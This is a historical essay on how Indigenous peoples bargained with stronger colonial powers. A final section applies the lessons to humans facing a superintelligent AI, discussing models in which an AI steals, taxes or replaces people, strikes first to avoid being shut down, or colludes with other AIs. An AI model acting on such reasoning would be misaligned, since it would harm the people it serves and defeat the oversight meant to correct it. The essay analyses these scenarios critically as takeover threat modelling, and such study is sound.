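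Trade did not protect the kingdom, because sugar production did not depend on the kingdom's survival. The Hudson's Bay Company, by contrast, would have lost its furs if the Cree had left. American buyers wanted sugar from plantations that white residents owned and immigrants worked, and those plantations could sell it whoever governed the islands. The planters and merchants who had grown rich from the treaty had more to gain from joining the United States than from defending Hawaii's independence. Under American rule, sugar production more than tripled between 1900 and 1930.

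## Where trade and treaties did protect

Some peoples kept their land or their independence for generations after their neighbours had lost theirs. Most of them traded with the newcomers and signed treaties, but so did the Creeks and the Hawaiians, who did not last as long, so something else must explain the difference. The peoples who lasted longer had a rival empire nearby, an army that made war expensive, modern weapons, supporters inside the stronger country, or settlers who wanted different land. Other peoples had each of these advantages and still lost, so the successes are weaker evidence than they seem.

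### Rival empires

The Haudenosaunee lived in what is now upstate New York, between the French on the St Lawrence River and the English on the Hudson. Both empires wanted their furs and fighters, and both claimed to rule them. In 1684 the governor of New France marched towards their villages with nearly 1,000 French soldiers and several hundred Indigenous allies, but his army fell sick and ran short of food. *Iroquoia* (Hopkins, 2025) recounts that the Onondaga leader Otreouti mocked the governor and said the Haudenosaunee depended on neither the French nor the English governor and would "buy and sell where we think fit".

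They could not yet make France respect this. French armies and their allies destroyed several Haudenosaunee towns between 1687 and 1696. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee made peace at a conference of more than thirty nations in Montréal. According to the Canadian Museum of History, the Haudenosaunee promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. They also kept their alliance with New York.

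Neutrality gave each empire a reason to leave an Indigenous nation alone. Suppose Britain could gain 85 units on average by seizing the nation's land. If an attack would drive the survivors to side with France, and they could help the French do 100 units of damage to Britain, Britain does better to keep the peace. Once France leaves, an attack is worth 85 units again, even if the nation has lost none of its fighters.

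The peace lasted more than forty years, and the Haudenosaunee kept some bargaining power for longer. In 1754, forty-seven traders complained that Mohawk men had boarded their boats with axes and taken their rum. Oneida men had also driven away colonists who offered to carry the traders' goods more cheaply across an important portage. The traders may have exaggerated, but New York's lieutenant governor did not raise the matter with the Mohawks and Oneidas. He could hardly risk a quarrel with them when war with France was about to begin.

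In the first part of that war, Britain's agent William Johnson spent nearly £20,000 in nineteen months recruiting Haudenosaunee fighters and keeping their leaders friendly. *Iroquoia* reports that only two Onondaga men helped defend Fort Oswego. By 1758 Johnson was refusing to help neutrals. When Cayuga visitors asked for a smith to mend their guns, he told them his smiths were busy with the weapons of men who fought for Britain.

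Britain captured Québec in 1759 and Montréal in 1760. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)* describes two treaties that Britain made that autumn with France's Indigenous allies. The treaties ended more than 150 years of French alliances in the St Lawrence valley. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, wanted to restrict the supply of ammunition to Indigenous men, and the Haudenosaunee could no longer get it from France. France formally gave up Canada in 1763. By 1770 colonial farms surrounded the Mohawk villages.

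The rivalry had never protected all Haudenosaunee land, because each empire had a reason to avoid war with the Haudenosaunee but much less reason to stop farmers from clearing more fields. The University of Groningen's *Final Stage of Conquest* argues that the alliance with Britain weakened the Haudenosaunee, who were losing territory in the east and south to settlers. According to *Iroquoia*, the Onondaga speaker Red Head told Johnson in 1753 that the French and English had hemmed his people in so closely that "we have hardly a Hunting place left".

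Being between two empires did not save the Natchez, who lived on the lower Mississippi in French Louisiana, within reach of British traders from Carolina. In 1729 a French commander demanded the site of one of their villages for a plantation, and the Natchez killed more than 200 colonists. Within about two years France and its Choctaw allies had destroyed the nation and sold hundreds of captives into slavery in the Caribbean. The British sold guns in the region but sent no army. Unlike the Haudenosaunee, the Natchez were too few to change the balance between the empires, and the French already had a much larger ally nearby in the Choctaw.

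### Making war expensive

The Comanches moved onto the southern Plains in the early eighteenth century and dominated them from about 1750. They traded horses, bison robes and captives for guns, metal tools and maize. In the 1770s their raids emptied villages in Spanish New Mexico. Spain made peace with them in Texas in 1785 and in New Mexico in 1786, offering trade and regular gifts. The peace in New Mexico largely held for the rest of Spanish rule.

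Spain was paying the Comanches not to raid, and it had a reason to keep paying because they could start again. They could attack a settlement and disappear across hundreds of miles of grassland before soldiers caught up. In the 1830s and 1840s they raided deep into Mexico. They gained much of this power by harming other people, including the Apaches they had driven from the Plains and the captives they enslaved.

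Disease, drought and the loss of the bison had badly weakened the Comanches by the time the United States defeated them. In September 1874 American soldiers attacked camps in Palo Duro Canyon, Texas. They killed few people but captured the horses and shot more than 1,000 of them. Without horses and bison, the people could not raid or feed themselves on the Plains, and the last independent Comanche bands surrendered in 1875.

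The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longer. Several Mapuche groups accepted peace with Spain in 1593, but a general uprising began in 1598. By 1604 the Mapuche had killed a governor and forced the Spanish out of seven towns, nearly everything Spain held on the mainland south of the Biobío River. Spain then paid for a permanent army on the frontier with silver from Peru. The Spanish also worried that the Mapuche might join forces with the Dutch, who briefly occupied the port of Valdivia in 1643.

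In January 1641 the Spanish governor and Mapuche leaders made a new peace at Quilín, which the king ratified in 1643. Americas Quarterly describes this as formal recognition of the Mapuche as an independent people, with the Biobío as the empire's southern frontier. *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*, by Machuca Sierra and Gloël, disputes that interpretation. It compares the agreements from 1593 to 1647 and finds no explicit recognition of Mapuche sovereignty in any of them. At Quilín, as in 1593, Mapuche leaders promised obedience to the king as his vassals.

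If Machuca Sierra and Gloël are right, the wording of the treaty is unlikely to explain the peace, since much the same promises, made in 1593, had failed within five years. The Mapuche had since shown that they could destroy Spanish towns. Several agreements between 1605 and 1617 still failed to end the war, so one great victory was not enough to bring peace either. By 1641 Spain had paid for another generation of fighting and still could not hold the south.

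Raids continued after Quilín, and the Mapuche launched a large attack in 1655. Otherwise, according to Americas Quarterly, neither side mounted a major offensive until after Chile became independent, more than 150 years later. The two sides kept meeting to renew the peace and settle complaints, and a busy trade in livestock, textiles and salt grew across the frontier. Trade made the peace more valuable, but the Mapuche had won their independence in war before most of that trade existed.

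Chile broke with Spain in 1818. Many Mapuche had fought for the king, whose treaties protected their position. An 1825 treaty still called the Biobío the dividing line between Chile and its Mapuche allies, but it also declared the Mapuche to be Chilean citizens living on Chilean territory. The new republic wanted to govern the whole country directly, and later it also wanted land for wheat. Between 1861 and 1883, its army occupied Mapuche country using railways and repeating rifles. The government left the Mapuche with reservations covering roughly a twentieth of their former territory.

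Other peoples resisted Spain almost as stubbornly but lost much sooner. The Diaguita peoples of the Calchaquí valleys, in what is now northwestern Argentina, fought for about a century. Spain defeated them in the 1660s and broke up their communities. It marched one group, the Quilmes, more than 1,000 kilometres to a settlement near Buenos Aires. The Diaguita had fewer people than the Mapuche and less room to retreat, so willingness to keep fighting probably doesn't explain why the Mapuche held out longer.

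### The Treaty of Wuchale

In May 1889 Menelik II, who was about to become emperor of Ethiopia, signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale. The Amharic text of Article 17 allowed him to use the Italian government's help in dealing with other countries, but in the Italian text he agreed to do so, which would have put Italy in charge of Ethiopia's foreign relations. Italy told the other European powers that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik learned of this in 1890, when Queen Victoria replied to one of his letters that Britain would communicate with him through Italy.

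The two texts differed about as seriously as the English and Māori versions of the Treaty of Waitangi. But Menelik did not depend on an Italian court to interpret article 17. He rejected the treaty in 1893, and when Italy invaded from its colony of Eritrea, he raised an army of about 100,000. On 1 March 1896 it defeated about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops at Adwa, killing more than 6,000 of them. In a new treaty that October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's full independence, although it kept Eritrea.

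Menelik had built up a stock of modern rifles over many years. He paid for them partly with ivory, gold and coffee, much of which came from peoples he had conquered in the south. French merchants sold him guns through their port on the Red Sea, Russia sent some, and Italy itself had supplied thousands while it hoped to make him an ally. No single supplier could disarm him by cutting him off. Trade protected the weaker party here, but only because Menelik spent the proceeds on weapons.

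Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, also bought modern rifles and had his blacksmiths copy them. He fought France for sixteen years. But Britain restricted the arms trade through Sierra Leone, his main source of rifles, and the French captured him in 1898. The Zulu kingdom had thousands of imported guns, mostly old, when it destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in January 1879. Britain sent reinforcements and won the war by July.

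If Italy had been as rich as Britain, it might have sent more troops after its defeat at Adwa and won the war, as Britain did after Isandlwana. Instead, riots broke out in Italian cities, the prime minister resigned, and his successor made peace. Menelik also did not invade Eritrea, so Italy could accept defeat without losing its colony.

The settlement lasted 39 years, until Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia had joined the League of Nations in 1923, but the League's members did not fight for it. Several governments had stopped selling arms to both sides, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. Italy occupied the country until 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove it out during the Second World War.

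### Three chiefs in London

In 1895 the British government was preparing to hand the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to Cecil Rhodes's company, which had conquered Lobengula's neighbouring kingdom two years earlier. Three Tswana chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, sailed to England to object. They wanted to stay under the Queen's government, which had ruled their territory since 1885, because they expected the company to take their land.

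Missionaries helped them organise a speaking tour of dozens of British towns. Khama, a Christian who had banned alcohol in his country, was especially popular with temperance campaigners. The chiefs' supporters wrote to Joseph Chamberlain, the minister for the colonies. In November he agreed that each chief would keep a large territory under British protection. In return, they gave up a strip of land for a railway and accepted a new tax.

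Weeks later, about 500 of the company's men rode out of the protectorate to overthrow the government of the Transvaal, a neighbouring republic. The attack failed, and the scandal ended the plan to give the company the rest of Bechuanaland. The chiefs had already won their agreement, but they might have struggled to hold on to it if Rhodes had remained as powerful as he was in 1895.

Lobengula's appeal to London had failed six years earlier. In 1884 the Māori king Tāwhiao went to London to ask for self-government, and British ministers referred him back to the government of New Zealand. The Tswana chiefs had a better chance than Tāwhiao because Bechuanaland had no settler parliament and the company could not take over the protectorate without the British government's approval.

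The chiefs' success lasted until Botswana became independent in 1966, with Khama's grandson as president. Most of the land stayed in Tswana hands, and the chiefs kept running many local affairs. But Britain had the final say for those 71 years, so the journey to London protected their land much more than their sovereignty.

### Farmers who made their own land

French settlers known as Acadians farmed around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada, from the early seventeenth century. They lived beside the Mi'kmaq, who hunted, fished and gathered in the surrounding country. By 1755 there were about 16,000 Acadians and fewer than 2,500 Mi'kmaq, yet historians have found almost no violence between them. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) tries to explain why.

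The Acadians mostly farmed salt marshes they had drained themselves. They built earth walls about five feet high, with wooden gates that drained fresh water at low tide and kept the sea out. The marshes made excellent farmland, and the Acadians left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq. The two peoples traded furs and meat for crops, cloth and tools, and some intermarried.

Candela and Geloso think the weakness of the colonial government was a more basic cause. Suppose 100 settler families could gain 1 each by seizing the uplands in a war that cost 150. If they had to pay for the war themselves, each family would lose 0.5. If a million taxpayers in Europe paid, the families would gain and the taxpayers would hardly notice the expense. Neither France nor Britain did much to govern or defend the Acadians, so the Acadians would have had to pay for any war they started. Their parish assemblies also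 sought near-unanimous agreement, which made it hard for a few families who wanted land to take everyone to war.

The fur trade alone is a poor explanation. Candela and Geloso point out that regions such as Québec, New York and New England had far larger fur trades but also frequent wars. Acadia was also not too poor to be worth fighting over. They estimate its output per person in 1701 at 1.7 to 2.1 times Québec's, and the uplands included good farmland.

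But a weak government did not always bring peace. Farmers on the frontier of the Dutch Cape Colony wanted grazing land and water that the San were using. They organised their own armed bands, with little official help beyond gunpowder, and killed about 500 San hunters in 1774. The marshes, and the religion that Acadians and Mi'kmaq came to share, may therefore have mattered as much as the lack of an army.

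In 1755 British forces began deporting the Acadians, under pressure from New Englanders who wanted their farms. They shipped out about 7,000 people. The settlers who replaced the Acadians had government backing, and in the 1760s they built farms, shipyards and lumber mills on Mi'kmaq village sites. The Mi'kmaq lost their safety even though they had not broken any agreement with the Acadians.

Even without the deportation, the peace might not have survived. Candela and Geloso estimate that the Acadian population grew 4.73 percent a year from 1710 to 1755, fast enough to double every fifteen years. At that rate there would have been about 128,000 Acadians by 1800, and they would probably have run out of marshland to farm.

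### Selling goods that did not exist yet

Villagers in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century had almost none of these advantages. They collected ivory, beeswax and wild rubber around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came from the direction of the Angolan coast to buy these goods. The traders controlled the supply of guns, could choose which villages to attack, and could leave with whatever they stole. Refusing to deal with violent traders would not have helped, because the villagers could not stop them from coming back.

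*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) argues that the villagers made theft unprofitable by keeping very little worth stealing. They took cloth, tobacco and alcohol on credit and promised to pay with rubber and ivory, which traders could not steal because the villagers had not yet gathered them.

His argument works for a caravan with the following profits after travel costs. These illustrative figures assume that the caravan values a later profit at 80 percent of the same profit now.

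| What the village does | Caravan stays home | Caravan trades | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a large stock | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Keeps little and sells only what it has | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Keeps little and sells future goods on credit | 20 | 32 | 10 |

The caravan plunders a village that keeps a large stock, and doesn't bother to visit one that keeps little and sells only what it has. Credit lets the caravan trade with a village on the scale of a large stock while leaving little to steal. The caravan earns 40 later, which is worth 32 to it now, so it trades. A caravan that valued later profits at less than half their face value would stay at home.

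Credit also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers alive, since a dead hunter could not pay for the cloth he had received the year before. Leeson writes that debt turned villagers from "targets of violence to productive assets". Because a raid by another caravan could wipe out the loan, he reports, creditors had an incentive to deter other traders from attacking their debtors, though his evidence that they did so is thin.

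This arrangement worked badly for wealth that a caravan could take away at once, such as cattle or enslaved people. Suppose a village's cattle raise the profit from plunder from 10 to 28. The caravan in the table still prefers credit by 4, but a less patient one would steal the cattle. Leeson thinks this is why villages demanded payment before trading. In this example, the patient caravan would pay up to 4. Such payments helped cover villages' losses to traders who robbed them instead. Villages often asked for things they could consume quickly, such as alcohol or an ox to slaughter, so that the payment didn't become something else to steal.

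Leeson relies on the reports of about twenty European travellers. The travellers rarely mention this kind of credit in the first half of the century, when traders mainly wanted slaves, but often mention it later, when traders wanted ivory, rubber and wax. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that ivory and rubber took months to collect. One traveller thought people would hardly bother to gather them without payment in advance, so villagers might have asked for credit even if nobody had threatened them.

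Credit did not end the violence either. When one chief could not pay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats. The Choctaws lost territory over their debts, but this village could not, because the traders wanted goods that the villagers had to gather and had no use for the land. The mechanism works only when the valuable thing is future work rather than land, because people cannot hide land or promise to produce it next year.

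Future work is safe only if the stronger party cannot force people to do it. The caravans came and went, so they would have had difficulty supervising villagers in the forest. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium had permanent posts and soldiers. Wild rubber was just as hard to steal before it was gathered, but from the 1890s the agents forced people to gather it, often by holding women hostage until the men brought in enough. Millions of people may have died from the violence, hunger and disease of those years. The 2004 version of *Trading with Bandits* dates the arrival of Portuguese control in the region Leeson studied to between about 1895 and 1910, after which villagers there were dealing with a government that could stay.

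### Delay and prevention

| People | Main protection | Approximate period | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee | Rival empires | 1701–1760 | France's defeat |
| Comanches | Costly war | 1750–1875 | Disease, loss of the bison, American army |
| Mapuche | Costly war | 1641–1883 | Chilean conquest |
| Ethiopians | Imported arms | 1896–1935 | Italian invasion, reversed in 1941 |
| Tswana | Allies in Britain | 1895–1966 | Independence |
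| Mi'kmaq | Settlers who used other land | 1600s–1755 | Deportation of the Acadians |
| Central African villagers | Future goods sold on credit | 1850s–about 1910 | Colonial rule |

Only the Ethiopians and the Tswana came out of the colonial period with a country of their own. The Mapuche held out more than three times as long as the Tswana needed to, but they faced a new state that intended to stay, whereas Britain was giving up its African colonies by the 1960s. Delay could thus bring lasting protection if it continued until the stronger power no longer wanted to rule, but the Tswana chiefs could not have known in 1895 how long that would take.

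Rivalry between empires could only delay a loss, because the weaker people had little control over who won. Demand for furs also gave the Cree only temporary protection, because they had little control over it. An army was more dependable, but only while it could match the enemy's. The Comanches and Mapuche could no longer do this once they faced railways and industrial weapons, and Ethiopia did it for one war. Political allies could protect a people with little or no army, provided that the allies' government had the power to decide and nobody offered it enough to change its mind.

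The Tswana were fortunate in that last respect, because much of their country was too dry for farming. The Griqua, to their south, had also sought British protection. After prospectors found diamonds in Griqua territory, Britain annexed it in 1871, and within about ten years the Griqua had lost most of their land. Botswana has some of the richest diamond deposits in the world, but geologists did not find the first big one until 1967, the year after independence.

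## What the record implies for humans bargaining with a stronger AI

Trade helped Indigenous peoples most when their neighbours wanted something only those peoples could supply, such as furs from a northern forest, and much less when their neighbours wanted their land. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence bargaining with humans would want the things people make and do, or the land, energy and minerals they live on.

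Some writers argue that trade or property could protect people even from a far stronger AI that cared nothing for them. Their arguments differ mainly in whether they depend on human work staying valuable.

### Taxing people or replacing them

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy or steal the zinc, and it gains more by stealing unless something hinders the theft. Thompson then makes the humans' position in this scenario steadily worse.

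| Humans' position | What a patient AI does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishment would cost it more than the price |
| They can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a limited share | Taking more would drive them away |
| They can't punish theft or leave | Taxes them | Ruined people would mine less next year |
| The AI has only one chance to take from them | Pays in advance | It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined |

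On this account, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan.

Even if Thompson is right, people who can't punish the AI or make it pay in advance would live under what he calls a "rational autocrat". They would keep their lives and part of their income but lose self-government, much like the Andean communities that sent men to the mines at Potosí.

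Colonised peoples had versions of all these protections, and each had a weakness. In Thompson's model, humans punish a theft only if they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it. An AI could take a little at a time, keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing, just as settler states asked for one cession after another. Moving to a rival's territory is hard for people whose wealth is in mines or fields, and the rivals may cooperate, as Thompson acknowledges. European empires did so when they agreed on rules about which of them could buy land from which nation.

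The idea of taking payment in advance comes from Leeson's study of African villagers, who sold rubber they had not yet gathered. It worked against caravans that came and went, but not against King Leopold's agents in the Congo, who stayed and forced people to work. Thompson replies that a patient AI would feed, educate and care for enslaved people if this raised their output. Spanish colonists in the Caribbean had little reason to do so, because they could replace the workers who died.

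The model depends on human output being worth having. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. The AI could mine zinc better than people can, but its computing power has more valuable uses. If that stops being true, patience no longer protects people.

Suppose an AI that takes everything gets 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while taxing people brings in 40 every year. By Thompson's formula, it will tax them if it values income next year at more than two-thirds of the same income this year. Suppose it also has a third option, which is to take the 100, spend 300 on machines, and mine 60 a year for itself from next year on, because it no longer has to leave people anything to live on.

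| Value of next year's income compared with this year's | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 80 | −140 |
| 80% | 140 | 200 | 40 |
| 95% | 290 | 800 | 940 |

The least patient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and the most patient one gets rid of them, because the machines that replace them pay for themselves over many years. A superintelligence with no natural lifespan would be among the most patient.

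Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, such as through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But they would need to offer something it wanted, the same difficulty Yudkowsky raised about buying sunlight.

### Many small trades or one war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner may delete. They argue that an AI with goals of its own would expect its owner to shut it down, and so would have reason to strike first. People who understood this would have reason to shut it down sooner. The table gives one side's payoff in their model.

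| | The other side attacks | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000. The two villages that each sold their shared land faced the same problem.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the courts might not survive the war to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computer time. If each side gains 3 from every bargain, after 1,667 bargains each will have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

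This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. At 5 percent interest, one such trade a week forever is worth only about 3,200 today, so an attack that gains 5,000 is still the better option. One trade a day is worth about 22,000, enough to outweigh the attack. The fur trade likewise could protect land only up to a certain value.

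Peace and mutual attack are both stable results in Salib and Goldstein's model. A side that expects an attack does better to attack, even when the trades would be worth far more. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Hawaii is a reason for caution, because the planters and merchants who had gained most from trade with the United States also had the most to gain from ending the kingdom.

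Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work loses its value. Humans could sell resources for a while, but they would lose that protection once they had nothing left to sell, as an Indigenous nation did when it had sold its last hunting ground.

To explain how work might stay valuable, they describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI could copy itself, so it would not run short of time as the lawyer does. It would more likely run short of computer chips or energy, and the consequences for people would be very different:

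- If chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring people to look after its machines, since people don't need AI chips to live. It can pay them in energy or medicine.
- If energy is scarce, every person is using up what the AI lacks. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

People would be something like the Cree in the first case and the Khoe in the second. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI would build fusion reactors and so remain short of chips. But it could just as well learn to make chips cheaply and then be short of the power to run them.

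They expect legal rights to matter only for AIs of middling strength. Humans can control weaker AIs without giving them rights, and a strong enough AI would risk nothing in a war and gain nothing from trade. To keep AIs from becoming that strong, they would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's argument is meant to work even if human labour becomes worthless. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, reasons as follows:

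1. AIs earn wages and own property under the same laws as humans.
2. There are many kinds of AI, and new ones keep overtaking the old.
3. An AI that is useful today can therefore expect to become obsolete and live off what it owns.
4. If AIs took humans' property because humans were no longer useful, stronger AIs could later do the same to them.

Assadi compares this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide that property among themselves. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone would then wonder whose property was next, and people would stop working and investing. His main historical example is Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks seized most property. Russia was also in a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole fall.

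Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about this in February 2026 on AXRP, his podcast about AI risk, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan suggested that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produced anything. Assadi answered that the older AIs would know they would eventually be in that group. He added that even AIs that could never become obsolete might hold back, because the weaker AIs they employed could refuse to work for the same wages. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers.

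The history of the United States is strong evidence against the idea that seizing one group's property makes everyone else fear they will be next. The country took nearly all the land of the Indian nations while its own citizens went on buying farms, lending money and building railways. White Georgians entered a lottery for the farms the Cherokees lost. They had no reason to think they would be next, because the law treated Indian land differently from theirs.

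AIs might have more to fear than those Georgians did, because the best AI of one year may be obsolete the next, while a settler was never going to become a Cherokee. AIs would therefore be safer with a rule that left only humans unprotected. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since most divisions between groups never lead to war and mixed alliances of humans and AIs seem just as natural.

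Assadi can also reply that the United States and the Indian nations never shared a system of property. Hawaii is a better test, because the kingdom let foreigners own land from 1850, much as Assadi would let AIs own property. The newcomers grew rich, and some overthrew the government. They mostly left private estates alone, which supports Assadi, but the United States took the crown and government lands without payment. Native Hawaiians lost control of their country, and it is unclear whether Assadi's proposal would keep humans from losing control in the same way. He expects AIs to own most of the world's property eventually, whatever humans do.

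### Assadi and Filan on conquest

Filan brought up an argument he associates with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. Technologically advanced societies have sometimes met less advanced ones, killed them and taken what they had. Assadi answered that conquest rarely ended in genocide or the loss of all property:

- The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land.
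- Some Indian princes kept their estates throughout British rule. Those of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left.
- The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

Filan thought expropriation was more common than that and mentioned the Romans, who enslaved people they conquered. Assadi replied that Rome did not take most of the land in Gaul, and that cases like Carthage were unusual.

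Assadi is probably right about most conquests, but his examples suggest that this is because conquerors such as Spain, Britain and the Mongols wanted subjects who would work and pay taxes. Where settlers wanted the land for themselves, as in the United States, Indigenous peoples lost almost everything. Assadi's argument is meant to hold when AIs have no use for human labour, but his examples support it least in that case.

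Assadi accepts that the United States came close to total expropriation but says this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. On the AXRP podcast, he says Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could have the rest. Assadi says this was working, especially among the Cherokees. In his account, Jackson then broke the government's promises, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep settlers off Cherokee land. Nations farther west learned not to trust the United States, which made later wars worse.

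Filan objected that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. If each of many AIs had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, one of them might start, and the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the intruders on Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson. Assadi blamed a bad political system or bad voters.

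Filan also noted that Jefferson's plan was a partial expropriation. Assadi agreed, calling it a "semi-coerced sale" that was economically rational but not necessarily just. Filan asked whether humans might avoid extinction but lose a tenth of their property in a war. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no rights. He said that if humans denied AIs rights or fought them anyway, humans might end up like the Cherokees, with something, but less than they were due.

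By Assadi's own figures, Jefferson's plan would have taken about nine-tenths of the Indian nations' land. The claim that total expropriation is rare would therefore still hold if humans lost nine-tenths of their land.

It is also doubtful that Jefferson's policy was working, or that Removal was a departure from it. The Cherokees became successful farmers, but this gave them more reason to keep their land, and their elected government refused to sell. Jefferson had meant to get land partly through Indians' debts, and in 1802 his government had promised Georgia to remove the Indians there.

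Whether Removal was irrational depends on whose interests count. After 1840 the United States fought more battles than it signed treaties, as Assadi's argument predicts, although a larger army and the move onto the Plains could also explain this. But Native nations in the West kept signing treaties into the late 1860s, so distrust did not stop the government from making deals. The Georgians who won Cherokee farms in the lottery gained from Removal and didn't have to fight the Lakota forty years later. Fear of losing others' trust will restrain an AI from taking property only if that same AI would be harmed by the loss of trust.

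### Tasmania

Assadi thinks the British colonisation of Tasmania is the best example of a total expropriation that served the expropriator's own interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. In Assadi's account, its small population gradually lost most of its technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire, though he notes that others dispute this. He says the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. Colonists killed many of them, the government removed the rest to a penal colony, and they gradually died out.

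Assadi gave two reasons why AI would differ from the colonial case. The gap in capability between colonial powers and Indigenous peoples was enormous from the beginning, and they had never shared a system of property. Filan answered that the gap between AIs and humans would presumably become that large at some point. Assadi agreed but expected that by then AIs and humans would have lived under the same property laws for a long time.

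Tasmania was less exceptional than Assadi suggests. The British arrived in 1803, when a few thousand Aboriginal people lived there. In the 1820s the colony gave settlers large grants of open grassland for sheep, including much of the best hunting country. Aboriginal people fought back and killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,000 men across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal people out of the settled districts, but the men captured only two.

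After force had failed, George Augustus Robinson, working for Governor Arthur, travelled with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting. About 200 people went to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. By 1847 only 47 were left. In 1846, several of the men had petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had not been prisoners but had freely given up their country to Arthur. They evidently believed they had made an agreement and that the government had broken it.

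Nor did the Tasmanians die out completely. Many people today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, among others.

The difference in technology probably mattered less than what the colonists in Australia wanted. They needed grass for their sheep, and the government supplied convicts to do the work, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. Humans would be in a similar position if an AI wanted their land or energy and had machines to do its work. Sharing property laws with the AI for longer would help humans only if it still had a reason to obey them.

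### Where humans differ from colonised peoples

Humans would begin with advantages that no Indigenous nation had. They build the AIs, own the computers and write the first laws, whereas Indian nations had no part in making the law that governed their land sales. AI companies can also at least try to choose what an AI will want, which Indian nations could not do with settlers. Assadi thinks the companies are already fairly good at this and gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's AI, which he thinks loves people.

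Assadi also thinks companies could train AIs to hand over their wages voluntarily. Filan objected that a company able to do that could train an AI to do whatever the company wanted, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to align, but later ones will drift from their makers' values because some kinds get copied more than others. He sees property rights as a second line of defence when that happens.

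Another advantage for humans is that much of what an AI needs is easy to break. An army can burn crops, but the land will still be there next year, and the Khoe had no way to make their pastures worthless to the Dutch. A damaged data centre, by contrast, may never run again. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could even build a system that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if AIs took over.

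AIs' ability to copy themselves counts against these advantages. Colonies could add people only by bringing them across an ocean or spending twenty years raising a child. Filan pointed out that conquest is more tempting for an AI because it could run copies of itself on the computers it captured, whereas the Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves.

AIs might also stop needing human partners. Fur companies relied on Indigenous hunters, guides and interpreters, and the rival empires relied on Indigenous fighters. AIs now depend on people to run power stations and make chips. As machines take over that work, AIs could get what they need from one another.

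Filan suspects that AIs will also learn to cooperate in ways people can't follow. For example, they might simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether it cheats. Assadi replied that an ice cream seller on a beach can't follow everything Amazon does either, and Amazon doesn't take his property. But Amazon has no army, and the government over them both could punish Amazon if it did. Many Indian nations, by contrast, dealt with settlers who controlled the courts and the soldiers.

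The Māori in 1840 may be the closest historical parallel to humans' position today. They outnumbered Europeans by about forty to one and could set conditions for the newcomers, but by 1858 they were a minority.

### How fast the change comes

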